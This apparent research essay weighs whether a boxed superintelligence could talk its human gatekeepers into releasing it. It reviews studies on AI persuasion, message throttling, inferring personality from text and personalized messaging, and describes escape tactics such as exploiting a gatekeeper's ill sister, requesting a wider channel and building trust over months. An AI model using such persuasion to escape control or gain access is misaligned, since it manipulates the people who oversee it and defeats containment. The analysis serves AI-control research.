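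This is the best evidence for the objection, because the researchers removed the AI's whole advantage without making it less intelligent. But the throttled AI still matched the best human persuaders in the study, who moved listeners by almost 10 points. A laboratory that throttled its AI this much would still have something like a champion debater talking to its gatekeepers all day. It could throttle the AI further, but the experiment doesn't show how persuasive the AI would be at, say, ten words a minute.

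### Why fewer words persuaded less

The study's explanation is that a conversation persuades people more when it contains more checkable claims. Throttling cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell about half as much.

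But throttling changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The debaters' results also don't fit this explanation well. Coaching raised their total by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies they made between four and five claims per conversation. The throttled AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. In a comparison at equal numbers of claims, humans came out 1.4 points ahead of AI, a difference that could be chance. The debaters may have chosen their claims better or done something else that worked.

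Telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In the first of two experiments by Chen and colleagues, this instruction slightly helped three models but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 points to 13.

How much a text channel would limit a boxed superintelligence depends heavily on why extra claims persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offers three possible explanations but does not establish which is right. Each claim might add a little, or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. In either case, a narrow channel would weaken any speaker, however intelligent. The third possibility is that a longer list is more likely to include the one claim that a particular listener cares about. If so, today's AI makes up for not knowing its listener by making many claims, and a superintelligence that knew which claim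 would work on that listener could leave out the rest.

The throttling experiment also measured only opinions, and what changes opinions may not change behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with how far their opinions moved (r = 0.85), but not with whether they acted (r = -0.16, which could easily be chance). If facts aren't what gets people to act, limiting the length of the AI's messages may weaken its influence on Tom's opinions more than on his actions. The researchers who throttled the AI didn't do so in their donation experiment, where they could have tested this.

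### Time in contact

Slowing the AI down achieves little if it has unlimited time. The unthrottled AI wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation. At 55 words every 92 seconds, it would need about 53 minutes to write as much, plus the time Tom took to reply. Even if Tom's replies took up half of an eight-hour day, the AI could send him more than 8,000 words in that day. Those words may persuade him less when they arrive slowly, because he has time to think of objections, but the laboratory can't assume that a long conversation would affect him no more than a short one.

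Brief text messages can also build enough trust to get people to do something small. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 people exchange text messages with two partners for a week. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI instructed to keep its messages to 10 to 30 words. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app at the end of the week, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

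The experiment had so few participants that this is a difference of about ten people against four, and the two partners recommended different apps. It also had no group that talked with the AI for only an hour, so it can't show how much the week contributed. Tom would know that he was talking to an AI, and opening the box is a much bigger favour than installing an app. Even so, the messages in the experiment were shorter than the throttled AI's, and people still trusted the AI more than they trusted the human.

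### Forty characters at a time

Some people who think boxing might work have suggested a much narrower channel. In one version, the AI sends 40 characters at a time, using only the letters a to z and the space, to several gatekeepers who must all agree to release it. Each character is one of 27 symbols, so the number of possible messages is

27^40 ≈ 1.8 × 10^57.

In bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two possibilities, this comes to 40 × log₂ 27, or about 190.

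The number of bits strictly limits what the AI can say, but not how much a message can affect the person who reads it. Even a superintelligence can't fit a photograph or a long computer program into one 190-bit message. But a fire alarm needs only one bit, on or off, to empty a building, because the people inside already know what fire does. Similarly, if the 33-character sentence "i know what will cure your sister" moves Tom, it will be because of what he already feels about his sister, which the AI doesn't have to send.

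An extremely narrow channel can still provide a guarantee. Suppose the AI may send only a single yes or no. Tom can think about both possible messages beforehand, and if he would refuse after either, even a perfect persuader can't get out. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow about a million possible sequences, which is too many for him to consider. One 40-character message allows as many possibilities as 190 yes-or-no answers, including most of the short sentences ever written in English. At that point, the limit on the number of possible messages no longer gives Tom much reason to feel safe.

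Limiting the length of each message does little unless the laboratory also limits how many messages the AI may send in a given period. A 294-word reply would take about 44 of these short messages. The AI would need about seven minutes to send them at one every ten seconds, and six weeks at one a day.

### What a narrow channel costs

The laboratory built the AI to learn from it, but throttling made listeners feel they had learned less. Narrowing the channel to make a box safe can therefore make the AI less useful, because the facts that persuade people are often the ones the laboratory wants to learn.

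A narrow channel may also block explanations while letting dangerous instructions through. Human insulin has 51 amino acids, and biochemists write each as a single letter. An AI could spell out a protein of that size in two 40-character messages, but it would need pages to explain why the protein was safe to inject. The gatekeepers would be in the same position as Alice, who builds things for the AI without understanding them.

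The suggested solution is to ask only for insights that are easier to check than to discover. For example, the hint "try induction on the number of edges" is 36 characters long. It might save a mathematician a year of work, and she could check the resulting proof herself. But few of the questions people would want to ask a superintelligence have answers like that.

A less drastic restriction would be to forbid conversation, so that the AI gave one answer to each question and nobody could follow up, even to ask what it meant. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a single message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so a single message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The restriction would leave the AI with most of its persuasive power.

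Any tight limit also gives the AI a respectable reason to ask for a looser one. It could write "cure found but it needs more room" in 33 characters. Tom would only have to raise a limit that everyone in the laboratory already found annoying, not open the box, and the next day the AI might have a thousand characters.

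## What an AI can infer about a person from text

The AI also reads what the gatekeeper types. Proponents expect a superintelligence to learn enough from Tom's messages to know what would persuade him, and this expectation is most of their case for premise (4). Today's AI can estimate a stranger's personality from a few hundred words about as accurately as one of the person's Facebook friends could. It is much worse at predicting how that person will answer a particular question, and predicting an answer is easier than knowing how to change it.

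### From word counts to language models

Most of this research uses the Big Five, a model that describes personality by five traits: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). People get a score on each trait by rating how well statements describe them. Researchers then test whether a computer can estimate the same scores from something those people wrote.

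In the oldest methods, a program counts the words in categories, such as words about emotions, and researchers look for categories that people with high scores use more often. Later methods train a model on many texts labelled with their writers' scores. With a large language model, researchers can skip this training, paste in the text and ask for the five scores.

*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* describes Kosinski and colleagues' 2013 study, which used Facebook likes rather than writing, as one of the first to extract personality from people's online behaviour. In 2023, Staab and colleagues used language models to guess Reddit users' age, location and income from their posts. Such facts may be more useful to a persuader than a personality score, and people often reveal them unintentionally while talking about something else.

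Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates of 1,000 Facebook users and asked for each user's Big Five personality scores. The models' estimates correlated at 0.29 on average with the users' own questionnaire scores, which is about as accurate as models trained specifically for the task. For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had also provided ratings, which correlated at 0.30 on average with the users' own scores.

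### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

A correlation of 0 would mean that the guesses were useless for telling people apart, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they lined up perfectly with the real scores. At 0.3, the guesses account for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation between people. If the guesses and scores both follow the usual bell curve, the chance of correctly saying whether Tom is above or below average on a trait is

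1/2 + arcsin(0.3)/π ≈ 60%.

If an AI guesses that someone is more agreeable than 84% of people, the best estimate of that person's real position is only about the 62nd percentile, and they could easily be anywhere from the 6th to the 98th. An advertiser with a million customers can make money from guesses that are only slightly better than chance, but a boxed AI has only a few gatekeepers and needs to be right about one of them.

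The models that Peters and Matz tested got much of their accuracy from just 20 updates, or about 340 words, and most of the correlations were close to their maximum well before 200 updates. A laboratory therefore couldn't hide Tom's personality by having him type less. But the models scored the updates in batches of 20 and the researchers averaged the results, so no model saw a person's whole history at once. An AI that could connect what Tom said in March with what he said in October might learn more from a year of conversation.

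### Better readers and better questions

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, asked seven commercial models to score people's personalities from video diaries or from recordings of whatever was on their minds. The average of the models' scores agreed best with the people's own ratings. The University of Michigan's announcement of the study, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, reports that the AI often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family had in other research, though it notes that the study itself didn't test this.

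Asking a model directly can also fail. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 mini to infer the personalities of 518 people from interviews averaging almost 3,000 words each, and its guesses were nearly worthless. When they instead trained GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of the interviews and tested it on the rest, it did very well on some traits but no better than GPT-5 mini on openness.

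| Study | Text | Method | Correlation with self-rating | Chance of placing a person on the right side of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook updates | GPT-4, asked directly | 0.31 | 60% |
| Wright and colleagues | Streams of thought | Several models, asked directly | 0.42 | 64% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | GPT-5 mini, asked directly | -0.09 to 0.16 | 47% to 55% |
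| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | GPT-4.1 mini, trained | -0.14 to 0.72 | 46% to 75% |

The 0.72 for conscientiousness is impressive but may be too high. The people came from five groups, including firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and the interviewers asked each group different questions. If firefighters are more conscientious than students on average, a model could do fairly well just by detecting talk about fires. That wouldn't help it tell which firefighters, or which gatekeepers, are more conscientious than others. On the other hand, the questionnaire had only two items per trait, and the noise in such short measures makes any method look less accurate than it is.

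*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) is the source of the 0.42 figure, and it also lists results between 0.37 and 0.53 for models trained on real people's interviews and stories. In the paper's experiment, one AI wrote life stories in the voices of 290 real people, based on detailed personality profiles, and another AI estimated the profiles from the stories. The estimated and original profiles correlated at 0.75. Wigler and colleagues warn against comparing this with results from human writing, but it suggests that AI can read personality well when the text reveals a lot of it. Inferring personality from human writing may be hard largely because people reveal less of it when they write.

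An AI can infer more about a person if it can ask questions. Chawota (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, reports that questions designed to bring out a trait gave more accurate scores than general ones, because the answers contained more relevant material. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews a study in which correlations averaged about 0.44 when the conversation was an assessment and were lowest when the model acted as an assistant. So a boxed AI that only helps someone with their work may learn less about them than one that asks about their weekend.

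### Simulating a particular person

Proponents imagine an AI that tests arguments on a simulated Tom, but simulating him would require much more than five scores. The best-known attempt to simulate real individuals is Park and colleagues' study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the interviews to a language model, and had it predict each person's answers to a long social survey.

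*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the headline result of 85% means the simulations matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched 68%. Simulations that knew only facts such as age and sex scored about 70% on the same measure, so two hours of interview added about 15 points.

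Even a simulation that has no information about a person can score well on a measure like this, because most people give similar answers to many questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulations of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then gave both the people and their simulations 19 new studies. The simulations were 74.8% accurate on average, where 100% means matching every answer exactly. Simulations given only demographic facts scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The average correlation between the simulations' answers and the people's, which measures how well the simulations predicted who would answer higher than whom, was only 0.20.

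*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with a simple method that guesses the average answer for everybody. The simple method was more accurate in all four datasets. The models' predictions captured what people in general would say but little about how any one person differed from them.

People's unpredictability explains only part of the failure. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and roughly 61% of the variation around the average answer persisted. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question. For example, a person may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and a general description of that person won't reveal either. The language model recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences, compared with 58% for people's own earlier answers.

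The models recovered about a quarter of the question-specific differences in which policies people supported, but less than 1% on the other questions. They probably did better on policy because the records included each person's party and ideology. This suggests that a boxed AI couldn't predict well what Tom thinks about opening the box from general knowledge of his character. It would learn far more by getting him to talk about opening the box.

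### Persuading a target who volunteers nothing

In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could use this ability to persuade, and compared o3 with human persuaders.

In their game, the persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. That makes nine facts, all of which the persuader knows, while the target is missing four. Two of those four would move the target to the persuader's proposal, but the other two would ruin the plan, so telling the target everything always fails. A persuader who mentions n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins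 with probability

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n].

The term in front is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then hitting both useful ones. The result peaks at about 7.5%, when n = 6.

In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the rest it had to find this out by asking. The target in the first experiment was a bot that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered anything, and changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better for it. In the second, people played the bot's part with values the researchers assigned them. In the third, people acted on their own values.

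| Target | What the target knows and values | o3's success | Human persuaders' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When o3 could see what the bot knew and wanted, it chose the right facts far more often than humans did, but it did no better than chance when it had to find this out. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts, 5.3 per game compared with 2.5.

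Against people, o3 asked almost no questions (0.4 per game when their assigned values were hidden) and still persuaded them about half the time. The same conversations would have persuaded the rational bot in only 2% of games. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without the kind of planning the bot required. People volunteer what they want, so the persuader doesn't need to ask, and their values can also change. In one game, o3 tried to change a person's values by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

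The human results are weaker than they look in the table. o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the persuader was shown the target's knowledge and values, so the experiments don't show that o3 beats humans at persuading people it has to figure out. The researchers also dropped more than half of the games in the third experiment, mostly because the target's initial choice didn't fit the values inferred from a survey. This left o3 with 18 games in the "shown" condition, and it succeeded in 17 of them (94%).

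Given what they had heard, the people in the second experiment never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better, so they weren't simply gullible either. Some proposals were good for both sides, and people willingly accepted them. A gatekeeper who thought release would help everyone might be just as willing to agree to it.

These experiments weaken one common argument for premise (4). Current AI persuades people well, but perhaps only by giving everyone a lot of good arguments, so its success isn't evidence that it models them. This doesn't make a boxed AI any safer, since Tom could give way to an argument that wasn't designed for him. Trials of tailored messages test whether fitting the argument to the person adds much.

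### Predicting Tom and changing his mind

Suppose the AI predicts that Tom will refuse every request for release, and he does. Its predictions are all correct, but they don't help it get out, because it still doesn't know what would have made him agree. To know that, it has to predict how he would respond to things nobody has ever said to him. Doctors have the same problem when they can predict which patients will die but not which treatment would save them. They usually solve it by running trials, where some patients get the treatment and others don't.

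Some people doubt that AI will become superhuman at persuasion because a model learns mostly by reading what people have written, and gets very little practice at saying something to a live person and seeing what happens. Chess programs could practice by playing millions of games against themselves, but conversations with real people are slow and expensive. If social skill depends on live practice, an AI could be brilliant at physics and still be clumsy with people.

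An AI could practise on real people, though. The model that picked replies in *Levers* had learned from real conversations, and AI companies have enormous numbers of chats, including some in which users say an argument has convinced them. But these chats are about ordinary opinions, and no company has a collection of conversations in which gatekeepers released a superintelligence. The AI could practise on Tom himself, but he would remember its failures.

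An AI could practise more cheaply on simulated people. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from old London trial records. Some practised only on simulated courts that weighed evidence by the rules of probability, while others also faced courts with human-like biases, such as clinging to what they already believed. The varied practice made the models 2.5% to 12% better at changing beliefs, even when the listener was GPT-5 mini, a more capable model. But the listener was an AI, so we don't know whether the skill would carry over to people.

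Practice on simulated people wouldn't carry over well to real people if the simulations were unrealistic. In the study that compared text with audio, Moore and colleagues also recorded people's beliefs after every message. About half of the people barely changed their beliefs, while the others changed them a lot early on and then partly changed back. Ordinary language models playing the listener didn't reproduce these patterns. An AI judge rated their behaviour about 64 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people, and a naive persuader changed their beliefs too easily.

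A simulator that explicitly tracked the listener's related beliefs scored 81, so better practice partners are possible. But that score measures how human the simulator seemed in general, and a simulator can seem human without imitating Tom accurately.

### Whether these are limits of particular models

Proponents answer that these failures are specific to particular models and are weak evidence about a superintelligence. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and has since replaced it with stronger models, so the 6% figure is out of date. A superintelligence might also need far less practice than current AI does, as a person who understands engines can often fix one they have never seen.

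*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could create chosen beliefs in simulated characters without talking to them. For example, a model might have to make a hotel guest believe that the bedside clock was in the cupboard when it wasn't, by controlling who was in the room when the clock moved. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. All the models and the humans did worse at creating false beliefs than true ones.

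GPT-5 therefore seems able to plan how to change a belief, at least in a toy world. But the characters only watched and never argued, and the model didn't have to find out what they wanted. o3 failed at finding that out, as did OpenAI's earlier o1-preview.

Newer models haven't been reliably better at simulating individuals. When Ahn and colleagues tested how well models predicted people's differences from the average answer, GPT-4.1 explained 4.4% of the variation, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two others explained 2.2% to 3.4%. Extra training on human answers made the predictions more varied but less accurate about the question-specific differences between people. A simple statistical method explained 9% using the same personal records, though it also had other people's answers to the question. The records therefore contained useful information that the language models missed, and a superintelligence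 would presumably miss less of it. It could also ask Tom for whatever the records left out, if it knew better than o3 what to ask.

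## Whether knowing a person makes an AI more persuasive

Proponents expect a superintelligence to succeed where human persuaders fail because it would fit every message to the gatekeeper. Researchers test this kind of tailoring, which they call personalization, by comparing an AI that is given facts about a listener with one that isn't. In the largest trial, the facts added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Some smaller trials found larger effects, but their results are less certain. No trial has tested an AI that has known someone for months.

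### Ads for extraverts and debates with strangers

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's early chatbots write ads and political appeals for people with a particular trait, such as an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Their seven small studies included 1,788 people. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

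Most of these studies compared ads that suited the reader with ads that suited somebody else, so they can't show whether a good fit helps or a bad fit hurts. Only the last study included generic ads. In that study, Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad based on their most unusual trait. The personalized ad for a weekend in Rome scored 0.43 points higher than a generic one on a seven-point scale, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip, though nobody in the study bought anything. The personalized ad for a pair of sneakers had no clear advantage.

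The best-known evidence for personalization is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated subjects such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, either with each other or with GPT-4. Some opponents saw six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. People who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without them. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Having the facts did not make human debaters more persuasive.

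But that comparison replaces a human with GPT-4 and adds the facts at the same time. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference (P = 0.04), but the calculation contained an error. According to the *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), the facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher (P = 0.07). The facts may have helped a great deal or not at all. Several papers from before September 2026 cite these debates as proof that personalization works, but the corrected result doesn't support that claim.

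### Larger trials and smaller gains

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had most of their 8,587 American participants read one message of about 200 words from GPT-4. Some messages were tailored using between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party. Tailored messages shifted readers' views by 4.8 points on average, and generic messages shifted them by 6.2. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that tailoring helped. Messages based on nine facts were also no more persuasive than messages based on one.

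*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in two experiments, one on immigration and one on schools. GPT-4's messages moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points whether or not it had tailored them. The experiments were large enough to detect a two-point difference but could have missed a smaller one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the study of nearly 77,000 British adults, could detect smaller differences. The researchers tested three ways of personalizing a conversation. In the simplest, the model saw the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. In the others, the researchers also used nine facts about each person, either to train the model or to train a second model that picked its replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and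 no method added more than one point. By comparison, telling a model to give facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive.

These experiments measured opinions, whereas *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions. Each of the 120 participants completed four tasks with an AI's help, such as choosing a job candidate or an investment. In two of the tasks, the AI secretly pushed for a bad choice. In one of those two, it also had the person's Big Five personality scores and their answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing.

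The profile's effect on the AI's success rate ranged from -18.8 to +20.1 percentage points across tasks, and none of these effects was statistically significant. Each task had only about 30 manipulative conversations with a profile and 30 without, so a gap of 20 points could easily be chance. In the task most like a gatekeeper's decision, where a coding assistant tried to get access to the person's whole home folder, the profile made almost no difference (-0.2 points).

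| Trial | People | What the AI knew | Gain over an AI without that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last study | 297 | One personality trait | 0.43 on a 7-point rating (Rome); unclear (sneakers) |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six facts | Odds up 49%, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One to nine facts | -1.4 points out of 100, possibly chance |
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 | Answers to a survey | No clear gain |
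| *Levers* | 76,977 | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine facts | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | 120 | Five traits and some experience | No significant gain |

### Simulated clients and real heartbeats

Two newer studies report larger gains. Han, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Ψ-Bench*, tested ten models on simulated clients. One AI model played each client from a written profile and scored how well the tested model had persuaded them. When the tested models could read the profile, their persuasion scores rose by 18% on average. A profile of the wrong person helped little. A small model trained to guess the profile from the conversation produced about half the gain.

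The result shows that current models can use a profile when it contains what matters. But a simulated client has no personality beyond its profile, so a persuader who reads the profile knows nearly everything about the client. Tom has forty years of history that no profile covers. Han and colleagues did compare their simulated clients with real people in 50 conversations, and the persuasion scores correlated moderately, at about 0.45, but only five people took part. Results from simulations also conflict, since Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant gain from profiles in 9,408 simulated conversations.

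In the other study, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen themselves. In half of the conversations, the headset passed their heart rate and pupil size to the model. Opinions moved towards the model's side in 25 of 47 conversations with these signals and in 12 of 46 without them. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale.

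This is a striking result for such a small study, but it may not mean that the model read people correctly. The model received the signals along with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In the other conversations, it had neither the signals nor the instructions. It also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, and a more assertive style might have persuaded people whatever the signals showed. Wei and colleagues could have tested this by giving the model another person's heartbeat. A boxed AI with only a text channel wouldn't receive a gatekeeper's pulse, although it might learn something from how long the gatekeeper takes to reply.

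### Why the trials disagree

The disagreement comes partly from what each trial compares. In Hackenburg and Margetts's trial, messages tailored to the reader moved people 4.8 points and messages tailored to the wrong person moved them 3.1, but generic messages did at least as well as either. Without the generic messages, the trial would have seemed to show a gain from personalization. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for charity appeals. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worst, while correctly tailored ones beat generic ones in one study but not in the other.

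A missing comparison group can also make personalization appear to increase persuasion. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three political experiments in which every participant received personalized answers, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. The researchers then ran a fourth experiment that included a group without personalized answers, and found that personalization was ineffective.

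Trials also measure different things. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people gave higher ratings to political ads that suited their level of openness. But people can find an ad persuasive without changing their minds. In one study, Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of an ad, and those whose personality it matched rated it higher but weren't clearly willing to pay more. Such ratings are weak evidence about whether Tom would open the box.

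The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find no effect, because they used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological ones. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts called this argument puzzling, since decades of research show that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes. They agreed that GPT-4 might not have tailored its messages enough. The later trial with Big Five scores weakens Teeny and Matz's explanation a little, but it was too small to refute it.

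Early models were clumsy with rich profiles. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a person's whole personality profile, it wrote one sentence for openness, another for extraversion and a third for conscientiousness. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize the main argument of every message in a sentence, and the summaries of tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. When tailoring a message, GPT-4 had changed how it presented the argument but not the argument itself. A superintelligence would presumably do better.

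Personalization also adds less when the generic message is already strong. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that AI-written ads tailored to particular personalities tied with ads by human experts. When the AI used general principles, such as appealing to authority or to what most people do, people preferred its ads over the experts' 59% of the time.

The format may also matter. The gains in *Levers* were tiny even in conversations that averaged about nine minutes, where the AI could see how people responded and personalization might work better than in a single message. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at a time, and Wei and colleagues set a similar limit. Perhaps knowing the listener helps a speaker more when there is room for only one argument, though two small studies are not enough to establish this. If it is true,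 a laboratory that strictly limits the length of its AI's messages would make knowledge of Tom more useful to the AI.

### How much people differ in what persuades them

However well an AI knows its listeners, personalization can help only if different arguments work on different people. Suppose an AI can argue for a policy by talking about jobs or about fairness, and that half the population cares more about each. The right argument moves a person 10 points and the wrong one 2. An AI that uses the same argument on everybody gets an average of 6 points. One that always knows which argument to use gets 10. But one that guesses correctly only 55% of the time gets

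0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 2 = 6.4,

which is a gain of 0.4 points, about the same as in *Levers*.

Now suppose people hardly differ. The right argument moves a person 6.4 points and the wrong one 5.6. Using the same argument on everybody still averages 6 points, and knowing each person perfectly raises that to 6.4. The gain is the same as before, but it can't grow, because the AI already knows everything useful about its listeners.

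A small measured gain could mean that current AI knows too little about people, or that knowing more would help little. Proponents need the first explanation to be true, but for politics the second looks more likely. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages tend to sway different groups in broadly similar ways. The models in *Levers* also knew each person's opinion and reasons, which should be much more useful than a guess about their personality. And if lack of knowledge were the main limit, models should have become more persuasive as researchers told them more, but nine facts about a person worked no better than one.

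Gatekeepers may differ more than voters in what persuades them. A good argument about immigration is probably a good one for most people, but an offer to cure a sister's cancer matters far more to a man whose sister has cancer. An AI that knew about her could choose what to offer him, whereas the political trials mostly tested whether an AI could choose better words for a fixed position. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to refer directly to the reader's details, so that nobody would notice the tailoring. Their trial therefore provides little evidence about an AI that openly promises to help a gatekeeper's sister.

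### From a few traits to a year of conversation

These trials are evidence against a common version of the proponents' reply, in which an AI needs only a short profile of a person to become much more persuasive. They are weaker evidence against the claim that an AI would become much more persuasive after talking with Tom every working day for a year. By then it would know which of its suggestions he had followed, what he does when he is tired, and which of his colleagues he trusts, which is information of a kind that none of the profiles in these trials contained.

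The 0.43-point gain in *Levers* is also an average, so personalization could still matter a great deal for a few people.

Long contact may also let an AI discover what its gatekeeper likes to hear. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people talk for a few minutes with versions of GPT-5 that were outgoing or reserved and argued for or against a position. People rated the AI as more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Whether it was as outgoing as they were made little or no difference. A boxed AI arguing for its release would have to disagree with a gatekeeper who thinks it should stay in the box, but it could agree with him on other subjects, such as his complaints about his manager. The experiment doesn't show whether trust gained this way would carry over to another subject.

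### What a fair test would need

A fair test would last for weeks, give the AI a full record of its conversations with each person, and end with a decision that requires the person to give something up. Researchers have run experiments with some of these features. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, another's had a questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third's had no information about them. This design isolates the effect of memory well, but asking for relationship advice is very different from resisting an AI that is trying to persuade you to let it out.

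Other experiments lasted longer. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people talked for four weeks with a chatbot that could draw on their past conversations, but it wasn't trying to persuade them of anything. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a collaboration with OpenAI, studied how a month of daily conversations changed people's preferences. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains more than 30,000 turns from repeated persuasive conversations, linked to people's psychological profiles. This data could show what kind of person is persuaded over time, but to show that the AI's knowledge of a person made the difference, researchers would have to give that knowledge to some AIs and withhold it from others.

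The donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* involved real money, but only a small amount, and each person talked with the AI only once. No published trial seems to combine long contact, a detailed history and a decision that requires a significant sacrifice.

A month of conversation builds trust as well as knowledge, so if people gave in more often to an AI with a memory, it might be because they liked it more. Researchers could deal with this by letting everyone talk for a month with an AI that remembers them. At the end, the AI would ask for something the person had promised to refuse, and giving in would cost the person's chosen charity $1,000. For half of the people, the AI writing this request could read the whole record of their conversations, while for the other half it would have only the subject and the rules. Both groups would have had the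 same relationship with the AI, so any difference in how often they gave in would come from its knowledge of them.

Such a trial would be hard to run. If 5% of people gave in to the general request and 10% to the personal one, researchers would need about 870 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need an ethics committee to let an AI use a month of private conversation against the person who had shared it.

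### What a laboratory gains by hiding its gatekeepers

A laboratory could keep the gatekeepers' names and files from the AI and forbid the gatekeepers to talk to it about anything except work. This would protect them only if personalization makes the AI more persuasive. In *Levers*, a model with a basic instruction to persuade moved people by about 8.3 points, and taking away its personal information would have reduced that effect by roughly a twentieth.

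Withholding personal information about Tom from the AI is sensible because it takes little effort and a superintelligence might use such information much better than current models do. But it would be a mistake to rely on this precaution. A few hundred words of ordinary typing already reveal something about Tom's personality, and the AI could still use the arguments that work on most people.

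## Whether a gatekeeper can be trained to refuse

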